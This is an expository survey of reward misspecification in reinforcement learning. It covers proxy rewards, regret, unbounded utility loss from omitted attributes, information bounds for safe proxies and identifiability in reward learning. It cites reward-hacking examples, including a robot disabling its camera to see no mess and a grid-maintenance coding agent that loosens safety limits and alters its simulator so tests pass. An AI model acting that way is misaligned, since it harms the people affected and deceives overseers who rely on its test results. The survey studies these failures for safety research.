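# Reward learning when the agent does not fully know the reward function

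## What it means not to know the reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function determines that number from the action and the situation. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research reports results on established benchmarks whose reward functions already exist, whereas the success of a real application depends heavily on the choice of reward. Household tasks, for example, have no built-in score, so either somebody writes the reward function or an algorithm infers it from human behavior, which is the task of reward learning. In both cases, the agent can end up pursuing something other than what people want.

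### A robot with three rooms to clean

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 2 and a clean kitchen 3. To turn this into a sequence of choices, suppose also that the robot cleans one room per step and its battery lasts two steps. The state then records which rooms are clean and how much charge remains, and each action selects the next room to clean.

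A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy is the total reward that it can be expected to bring, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, cleaning the kitchen and then the bedroom is worth 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8, and no other plan is worth more.

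Now suppose the owner forgets the kitchen and enters the rewards 1, 2 and 0. The robot optimizes these numbers, called the proxy reward, instead of the true reward of 1, 2 and 3, which correctly expresses what the owner wants. Its best plan under the proxy is the bedroom and then the attic, worth 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. The best plan under the true reward is worth 4.8, so the owner loses 4.8 − 2.9 = 1.9. This is the regret, the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best available one.

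Theorists also use regret to evaluate learning algorithms. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it as the expected loss, summed over episodes, from following the learner's policies instead of the optimal one. This definition takes the reward function as given. The robot in the example has zero regret under the proxy, and its training record would not show the missing 1.9. Even a small error in the reward can lead to large regret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy gives a slight reward to an intermediate step, and the policy that maximizes average proxy reward stays at that step and never reaches the real goal.

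### Four gaps in the agent's knowledge

In an **omission**, the objective leaves out something that matters, as with the forgotten kitchen. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. Since the objective does not include the vase, breaking it does not reduce the reward, and the robot will probably knock it over if that saves even a little time.

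Some omissions from a proxy reward are harmless. Skalse and colleagues consider a house in which all three rooms are worth 1 and the robot may clean any set of them. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. But a proxy that rewards only the attic ranks the attic (true value 1) above the bedroom and kitchen together (true value 2). In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about how harmful omissions can be when a proxy names only some of the things a person values.

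**Ambiguity.** Suppose instead that the owner writes nothing down and the robot watches her clean. She does the kitchen first. The rewards 1, 2, 3 fit this observation, and so do 2, 1, 3. The feasible set contains all reward functions consistent with the agent's information. Partial identifiability means that more than one function remains in this set even with unlimited data.

Part of this ambiguity makes no difference to behavior. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets the proof as an exercise. In a task that ends, adding a constant can change the ranking. A robot that loses 1 for each step in a maze has reason to leave quickly, but if 2 is added to every reward, it gains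 1 for each step and has reason to stay. In the house, the best first room is the same under both candidate rewards until somebody locks the kitchen. The robot, with enough charge left for one room, must then choose between the attic and the bedroom, and the better choice is different under each reward.

**Hidden reward.** The reward exists, but the agent usually does not see it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a human supervisor who scores a robot's work and then leaves. The scores stop, but the task is the same, since the supervisor would have given the same scores had she stayed. The paper models this by adding a second component to the MDP, a monitor, which shows the agent either the true reward or a blank.

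Not seeing a reward is different from seeing a reward of zero, because the zero gives the agent information about the reward function. Rewards the agent doesn't see still count toward its total. In one example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a robot can press a button to see its rewards but incurs a penalty for doing so. The best policy is to walk to the goal without pressing the button, although the robot has to press it at some point to find that policy. In a related setting from *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent sees a reward only when it chooses to incur a query cost.

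**Corrupted reward.** The agent may also receive a reward at every step, but one that may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) models this with a corruption function that maps the true reward to the observed reward. Its running example is a boat-racing game in which the agent finds a loop where the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

Sometimes the agent's own actions cause the error. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and disables its vision so that it finds none. Sutton and Barto's textbook model excludes this by convention. It treats the computation of reward as part of the environment, something the agent cannot change at will, because that computation defines the task. But a real robot's cameras and memory are part of the world it acts on. This kind of error is not sharply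 distinct from omission, and Skalse and colleagues treat the relation between corrupted and true rewards as exactly analogous to that between proxy and true rewards.

### Why more experience does not close them

Not knowing the reward function differs from not knowing how the environment works. A robot that is unsure how long its battery lasts or whether the attic door sticks can find out by trying. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows how much an agent can learn this way. The agent first explores an MDP without seeing any rewards. The number of episodes it needs grows with S²A/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the allowed error, multiplied by a factor that depends on episode length. It can then compute near-optimal policies for any reward functions it is given, however many, without more data.

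So an agent can learn all it needs about its environment and still not know what to do there. Jin and colleagues add that if the agent observes the reward on each visit, the same visits are enough to learn the reward as well. Each of the four gaps is a way this condition can fail.

Suppose the robot cleans for a thousand days. If the owner forgot the kitchen, the robot collects accurate readings of a proxy that gives zero reward for the kitchen. Amodei and colleagues note that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If the robot is unsure whether she prefers a clean attic or a clean bedroom, its own trips through the house don't show it any of her choices, so the feasible set of reward functions does not shrink. If a faulty dust sensor adds 2 to every score in the attic, the average of its readings there settles on 3 instead of 1, because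 averaging removes random noise but not a constant error.

An agent can sometimes still learn a hidden reward. If the supervisor scores rooms in the morning, the robot can work then and learn from the scores. For cases where some reward never appears, Kazemipour and colleagues consider all the processes that share the same states, actions, dynamics and monitor and differ only in their rewards. The agent cannot use its experience to tell these processes apart. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out that the agent in a monitored MDP may be unable to see the reward, whereas in a partially observable MDP it cannot see the whole state. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) study an agent that knows every transition but none of the rewards.

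The robot lacks evidence about the owner. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues build this into their definition of the problem. They start with an environment that has no reward function and add a channel through which the user can communicate, because the environment alone does not determine what the user intends.

### Why designers leave objectives incomplete

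The owner would struggle to fix this by writing a better list. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why with a comparison from law and economics. Someone who hires another person to act for them would ideally write a complete contract, which fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. On paper, a reward function does this, but real contracts fall far short. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

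The parties to a contract cannot imagine every circumstance, just as the designer of the box-moving robot did not think of a vase. Drafting also costs money and effort, so a clause for a rare event may not be worth writing. Similarly, covering a rare event in a reward function may not be worth an engineer's time.

Other terms are left out of contracts because a court cannot enforce what it cannot verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare these terms to rewards that no known technique can implement. For a self-driving car, arriving quickly without speeding or crashing is fairly easy to score, but making room for other drivers is hard to score. Rewarding the measurable part more strongly can then make the overall result worse. Economists give the example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, which leads the teacher to replace creative problem-solving with test practice. A fixed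 salary may produce better teaching. Similarly, a car may need a weaker reward for arriving quickly than its designers could provide.

Some incompleteness is deliberate. Two firms may leave a contract term open because they expect to know more next year, and a designer may release a system with a provisional reward and plan to revise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They argue by analogy and do not measure how often rewards go wrong, but each of their reasons applies to a careful, competent designer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also compares specifying rewards to the economist's problem of designing incentives for an agent.

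Unlike the robot, a person paid by the box to carry boxes will walk around the vase, although neither her contract nor the robot's reward function mentions vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the implied terms of her contract. If she broke the vase, a court could make her pay for the damage, her employer could dismiss her, her reputation would suffer, and she might feel ashamed. Courts and shared norms supply the terms her contract leaves out, but the robot's reward function has no such supplement. A robot might predict that people dislike broken vases, but the prediction would not affect its choices unless its objective took it into account.

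Adding a rule against breaking things does not solve the problem. The boxes may hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that machines will need to be able to predict what a community would condemn in a particular setting, but they offer no algorithm for doing so.

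In another respect the robot seems like the easier case, but only as long as its designer has given it the right goal. A human employee has interests of her own, so her contract must give her a reason to serve someone else's. A robot starts with whatever goal the designer installs. Once that goal diverges from what the human wants, the robot increases its own reward in ways that harm the human.

### One estimate or a distribution over rewards

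If the written reward function is probably incomplete, the agent could treat it as evidence about the true one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes this idea and reports promising results on toy problems. This approach requires the agent to hold a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single best guess.

Suppose the robot finds a stack of old newspapers in the attic. Throwing them out gives a reward of 2 if they are junk and −10 if they are keepsakes. Leaving them alone gives 0 either way. The robot starts with a prior, its probabilities before it sees any evidence, of 0.9 for junk and 0.1 for keepsakes. It then sees the owner straighten the stack and put it back. Suppose an owner would do this with probability 0.2 if the papers were junk to her and 0.6 if she treasured them. To get its updated probabilities, called the posterior, the robot uses Bayes' rule, multiplying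 each prior probability by the probability of the observation under each possibility and rescaling the products so that they sum to 1.

| Reward function | Prior | Probability of the observation | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Keepsakes | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Before the observation, throwing the papers out had an expected reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, which was better than leaving them. After the observation, the expected reward is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 10 = −1, so the robot should leave them alone. A robot that keeps only the most probable reward function still treats the papers as junk and throws them out.

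Using the probability-weighted average of the two rewards as the point estimate would have avoided that mistake. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so for a single decision with nothing more to learn, the average leads to the same choice as the full distribution. But the robot can't tell from the average, −1, that an answer from the owner could change its decision. If she can tell it which reward is correct, it gains 2 with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves the stack alone, for an expected reward of 1.5 instead of 0. Asking her is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 1.5. Assistance games, in which only the human knows the shared reward at the start, give the robot the same reason to learn from the human.

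The method's results depend on which reward functions the designer lists as candidates, their prior probabilities, and the assumptions about how people behave. Amodei and colleagues suggest a prior under which random changes to the environment are more likely to be bad than good, which would make the agent cautious about large effects. But if the designer never lists keepsakes as a possibility, their prior probability is zero and no observation can raise it. The omission is then in the list of candidates instead of the reward function. If people would straighten a stack of junk as often as a stack of keepsakes, the robot's probability that the papers are junk stays at 0.9 however many times it watches. The figures 0.2 and 0.6 are also assumptions about people, and if they are false, the model is misspecified. If the two numbers were swapped, the same glimpse of the owner straightening her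 papers would make the robot 96 percent sure that they are junk.

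## Optimizing a reward that leaves things out

The cleaning robot's owner lost 1.9 units of reward by leaving the kitchen out of the proxy reward. The loss stayed small because the robot had enough charge for only two steps and never made the kitchen dirtier. A more powerful agent can move resources from what the proxy omits to what it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this process and worked out when the resulting loss has no limit.

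### A budget shared by everything the human values

In their model, L numbers describe the state of the world, each measuring one attribute that a human values. The human's utility U(s) serves as the true reward. It is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. The constraint function C also rises with every attribute, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

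The human gives the robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of those J. The robot then changes the world gradually. The model assumes that the proxy utility eventually approaches its maximum over the feasible states, but does not specify the robot's algorithm or the path it takes.

One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the interface has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers therefore include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

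Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. The proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, and no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose the system moves resources evenly from the last two attributes to the first two.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
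| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises from 16 to 20, the highest value the budget allows, and then falls to about 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watch only the proxy cannot tell that true utility has started to fall. In the last step, the proxy rises by 0.14 while true utility falls by 1.86.

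Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that utility eventually falls below its starting value for every pair, and with the numbers above, all six pairs end at 14.1. In this example, a proxy with three of the four attributes would do better, ending at about 17.3, which is above the starting value.

### Why the omitted attributes fall

According to Theorem 1 of the paper, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. If one were still above it, the robot could lower that attribute a little and use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy utility would rise, so the state could not have been final.

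The human can end up better off. A recommender that started at (1, 1, 1, 1), with most of its budget unused, would raise the human's utility from 4 to the same 14.1. Whether the human gains or loses depends on the starting point and on how bad the lower bounds are.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which loss is certain and has no limit. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that respect the budget and have utility of at least u is compact, ignoring the lower bounds. A compact set includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction, so a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility to u or lower, however low u is, as long as the lower bounds let an omitted attribute fall far enough.

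The proof uses the same exchange as before. A continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set, so among the states with true utility of at least u, some state has the highest proxy utility. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state and spending the freed budget on an attribute in the proxy gives a feasible state with higher proxy utility. Every state with higher proxy utility than the starting state must have true utility below u, because the starting state has the highest proxy utility available at u or above. The robot eventually reaches these states and stays among them.

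The recommender example illustrates the argument with u = 16. Every state with a true utility of at least 16 has a proxy utility of at most 14, but the system can reach a proxy utility of 14.14. Once proxy utility passes 14, true utility is below 16, however the system got there.

Without compactness, loss is no longer guaranteed. Suppose there are two attributes, utility is s₁ + s₂, and the constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10. The states with utility 10 form an endless line. A robot that maximizes s₁ can move along this line forever without any loss to the human, gaining one unit of s₁ for each unit of s₂ it gives up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell address the general case by constructing an incomplete proxy and a route along which utility keeps returning to u or higher.

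### When utility can fall without limit

The recommender's possible loss is bounded, because lowering an attribute frees resources only while that attribute is above zero. The budget squares each attribute, turning −3 into 9, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The paper presents the example as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. The example's sets of acceptable states are compact, but the model also requires C to increase with every attribute, and it doesn't when attributes are below zero.

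A different budget shows what "arbitrarily low" means. Keep utility as the sum of four attributes, but let the constraint be

exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) ≤ 4.

The state (0, 0, 0, 0) uses the whole budget and is already the best available. A robot then maximizes s₁ + s₂, again moving resources evenly.

| s₁ and s₂, each | s₃ and s₄, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
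| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.73 | 1.2 | −2.3 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | 1.38 | −8.8 |
| 0.693 | −8.13 | 1.386 | −14.9 |

The proxy can always get closer to 2 ln 2, or about 1.3863, without reaching it. Each small gain requires s₃ and s₄ to drop further. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains 0.006 while true utility falls by about 6. Compactness is easy to check here because no attribute can exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. If the four sum to at least u, each must therefore be at least u − 4.16.

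If no attribute can fall below −5, true utility stops falling at about −8.6. How much an omission can reduce true utility therefore depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. The designer may know these limits no better than the attributes themselves.

The compactness condition also assumes that, for the human, things can always get worse. If no feasible state had a utility below −100, the set of states with utility of at least −100 would be the whole feasible set, which stretches to minus infinity in this model and so is not compact. Theorem 2 would then not apply. Someone who thinks that human values have a worst case, such as extinction, can therefore accept the proof and still deny that outcomes can get "arbitrarily" bad.

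Proposition 1 offers a test that is easier to apply than compactness. Define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The set is compact if three conditions hold. First, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and tends to zero. Second, U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Third, one more unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of budget. The idea behind the proof is that raising some attributes forever means lowering others forever. After some point, every transfer of budget from the falling attributes to the rising ones loses more utility than it gains.

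A utility with diminishing returns and a linear budget meets this test, for example when each attribute contributes −exp(−sᵢ) to utility and the budget limits the sum of the attributes. The exponential budget fails the third requirement, because an attribute far below zero uses almost no budget, but its sets are still compact. The proposition's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Sensitivity still explains the losses in the table. In the third row, spending budget on s₁ adds about 0.5 utility per unit, while taking it from s₃ removes about 159 per unit.

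### Proxies that include everything but weigh it wrongly

One obvious way to address harmful omissions is to list every attribute. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) test this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They report a criticism by Neth, who found the earlier result insightful but thought it considered too few types of proxy. A proxy might be simpler than human values and still account for every attribute. They therefore study proxies that rise with every attribute the human values but trade the attributes off at different rates than the human would.

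Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the attainable combinations of attributes are bounded, some proxy that includes every attribute will drive human value to a given level η or lower if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to the human. In the recommender, the worst state on the frontier is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. So a proxy that includes all four attributes can end up worse than the two-attribute proxy, which ended at a utility of 14.1.

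At least with simple proxies, only a large error leads to this outcome. If the designers weigh the four attributes 2, 2, 1 and 1 instead of equally, the system ends at a true utility of about 19.0 out of a possible 20. With weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 it ends at 12.8, and with 100, 1, 1 and 1 at 10.3. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that estimating how likely training is to produce one would require a probability distribution over proxies, which their model lacks.

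The paper also considers proxies that agree with human values in almost every state. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. The human values three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A proxy can match the human on the first three and assign 1.0 to the collision. This proxy is right in 75 percent of cases, but an agent that maximizes it crashes the trains. Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, and one such error among them is enough to cause a crash. For continuous worlds, the paper proves that a test of average agreement always leaves room for such an error, because the proxy can have a narrow spike in value at the worst state.

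A stricter test, one that limits how far the proxy can differ from the true value in any state, would rule this out. If the limit is 0.05, the state with the highest proxy value has a true value at most 0.1 below the best. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work, Cross acknowledges that such a limit excludes the worst proxies but considers it infeasible to guarantee one everywhere.

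How much harm heavy optimization does then depends on where the large errors lie. Several authors study this statistically as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If extreme errors, meaning large differences between proxy and goal, are more common than extreme values of the goal, a very high proxy score probably comes from a very large error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI is unlikely to avoid this problem, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a benign case in which the goal still reaches its maximum, even though the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks to zero among the highest-scoring options.

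### How much information a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. The designer writes the proxy, then the agent learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The objective is consequentialist, meaning that rewards depend only on outcomes, though an outcome can be a whole history of observations.

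True rewards lie between −1 and 1, so they can't fall without limit. The paper therefore defines catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The higher baseline is the best expected reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline comes from perfectly optimizing a reward function that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. The designer sets a safety threshold between the two baselines, and performance below it counts as catastrophic.

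Write v for the safety threshold and q for the lower baseline, which is the mean true reward under uninformed optimization plus half its standard deviation. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over possible environments. Write p for the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If the agent's expected reward is at least v, then

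bits in the proxy about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

The expression in square brackets is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, it equals 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 2.33 million bits.

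A toy case in the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose that each outcome is safe with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and that the outcomes are randomly divided into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent finds out and selects the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For a 50 percent chance of a safe result, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in about half the groups. A proxy with no information would do so in 1 percent of them. Going from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least 2.33 bits per group. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the proxy needs information about all million groups even though only one will be attainable.

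The designer must supply all this information. A message of k bits can convey at most k bits about the true reward, whether the message is program code or a set of human judgments. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the example needs at least 2.33 million such choices, although the same information would fit in about 290 kilobytes. If attainability were one in a trillion, the designer would need more than two trillion choices, which is prohibitive. The KL factor matters much less, since cutting q from 0.01 to one in a million raises it only from 2.33 to about 9.

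The paper applies the bound to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy rewards the agent for few outages and for code that passes simulation tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who thought of this could rule it out, but the paper argues that the list of possible failures is too long to write in advance. It suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that the contingency plan might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

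The first of these estimates is open to doubt, because describing an outcome in full is different from identifying a safe one. By the paper's own calculation, if a fraction f of outcomes is safe, identifying a safe one takes about log₂(1/f) bits, which is ten bits if one in a thousand is safe. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so the estimate would be right only if f were about 2 to the power of minus eight trillion. The paper does not estimate f or measure attainability for any real system.

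### Limited optimization can still help

The recommender gained 4 units of utility before it lost any. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they name Goldilocks' law. They start with the best policies available to someone with no information and give each the same probability. The agent then chooses a new distribution over policies to maximize λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence between the new distribution and the starting one, where λ represents optimization pressure. This multiplies each policy's probability by exp(λ × its expected proxy reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When λ = 0, the probabilities stay the same, and as λ grows, the agent concentrates on the starting policies with the highest expected proxy reward.

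The theorem states that for any limit on information, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ give a better expected true reward than the higher baseline. It requires only some chance that the policies in the starting mixture differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise. A small enough η keeps the information below any limit. As λ increases from 0, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small positive λ helps.

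The gain can be tiny. Suppose the mixture has two policies worth 0.6 and 0.2, so the baseline is 0.4 and the variance is 0.04. With η = 0.1 the rate is 0.004, and a pressure of λ = 0.1 adds about 0.0004. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the proxy a designer happens to have is suitable, and it gives no way to find the best λ without knowing the true reward. Developers of language models already penalize a model for moving away from its pretrained version or stop training early, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* interprets these methods as limits of this type. Cross and colleagues also favor limits on optimization and suggest quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of actions.

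### What the information bound assumes

The bound of 2.33 million bits depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes, so that the agent can't infer anything about one outcome's reward from another's. People's preferences are not independent in this way. An owner who wants her vase intact on Monday probably wants it intact on Tuesday, and a learner can generalize from one day to the next.

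Marklund and colleagues address this with a second version of the theorem, which divides the outcomes into cells. The reward is the same throughout each cell and independent between cells. The formula stays the same except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cell. They argue that this probably changes the bound little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If a cell's outcomes are either all attainable or all out of reach, the cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome, and the bound remains at 2.33 million bits.

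This result depends on the assumption that the outcomes in a cell are attainable together. If each of a cell's million outcomes is instead attainable independently, with a probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63 percent, and the bound drops to 3.7 bits. Even then, 3.7 bits may not be enough for safety, since a lower bound can be far below the amount needed. But the theorem's conclusion ranges from alarming to uninformative between these two extremes, and the paper offers no evidence about where real environments lie.

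The proof also requires that the attainable outcomes give no evidence about which ones people want. But a robot that enters a tidy house has some evidence of what people want, because the people who live there have arranged it to suit themselves.

The agent knows its environment perfectly and finds the exact maximum of the proxy over all policies. Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise concerns the limit of optimization, and neither result shows how capable a real system must be before it causes harm. Both results also assume a fixed proxy, and both papers discuss letting people revise it as a remedy.

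The abstract of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* claims that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. The paper's conclusion distinguishes an objective from a system trained on it. Developers often train a system with reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy it with frozen parameters, so it no longer learns. Such a system does not explicitly maximize any reward while in use, though it might still behave as if it did. The paper leaves the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work.

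## What human feedback leaves undetermined

An agent can learn a reward function from people's demonstrations of a task (inverse reinforcement learning) or from their comparisons of two attempts at it. Even with unlimited data and a correct model of how people act on their preferences, several reward functions may fit the feedback. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which ones do for the most common kinds of feedback.

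### Ambiguity and tolerance

We can treat a data source as a function f from rewards to data, where f(R) is the data that a person with reward function R would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the agent cannot tell R₁ from R₂, however much data it collects from that source. The function f therefore sorts all reward functions into groups that produce the same data, and the agent can at best learn which group contains the true reward. This grouping is the ambiguity of the source.

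For the robot that saw its owner clean the kitchen first, one such group contains every reward function that puts the kitchen first.

Whether this matters depends on what the robot will do with the reward. Let g(R) be the result that the designer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy in a certain house. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the source if, for every pair of reward functions,

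f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Choosing the first room to clean passes this test while the kitchen is open, but fails it once somebody locks the kitchen.

### Changes to the reward that leave the data the same

Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes that turn one of its members into another. The simplest change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling all rewards doubles the value of every policy, so the same policy remains best.

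Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the robot goes from the front door into the hall, for a reward of 0, and then cleans the kitchen, for a reward of 3, which ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Now let the hall have a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of 0. The first reward becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the second becomes 3 − 2 = 1. The total is 1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7, as before, because the bonus for entering the hall cancels the discounted penalty for leaving it. In general, shaping changes the total reward of a complete run by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so all plans from the same start keep their ranking. The potential of a state that ends the task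 has to be zero, because no later step would cancel it.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose an action ends the task in state x or state y with equal probability. The action's average reward is 2 if x gives 4 and y gives 0, and it is still 2 if the two rewards are swapped. Anyone who plans using average reward will treat the action the same way under both reward functions.

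All three changes, and many others, leave an optimal demonstrator's behavior the same. For example, she acts the same if the kitchen's reward rises from 3 to 300. Skalse and colleagues prove that a learner can infer from her policy only which actions are best in each state, even if she sometimes takes every action that ties for best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward of zero everywhere also fits if the learner assumes only that each action she takes is among the best. The learner can infer even less from her actual runs than from her policy, because the runs never pass through the states she avoids.

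A noisily rational demonstrator makes mistakes, but makes fewer when they would lose her more reward. In the standard model, she takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where the value includes later rewards and β measures how reliably she chooses well. If β = 1 and she chooses between a kitchen worth 3 and a bedroom worth 2, she picks the kitchen 73 percent of the time. If both rewards were twice as large, she would pick it 88 percent of the time. A learner that knows β can therefore infer the scale of the reward from her mistakes. A learner that doesn't know β can't, because doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same behavior. In either case, the learner can't detect shaping, which shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, or redistribution.

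Comparisons can reveal more. A person sees two fragments of behavior with total rewards G₁ and G₂, and prefers the first with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

If she can compare fragments of any length, including single steps and empty fragments, her answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Entering the hall is worth 0 under the original reward and 1.8 under the shaped one, so her answers about that single step would differ between the two rewards. A comparison between a run that ends in x and a run that ends in y would reveal the redistribution.

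The table lists whether each change leaves the data the same, given a known β where the person is noisy.

| Data source | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | No | No | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | No | Only if all starting states have the same potential | No |
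| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Yes | No | No |

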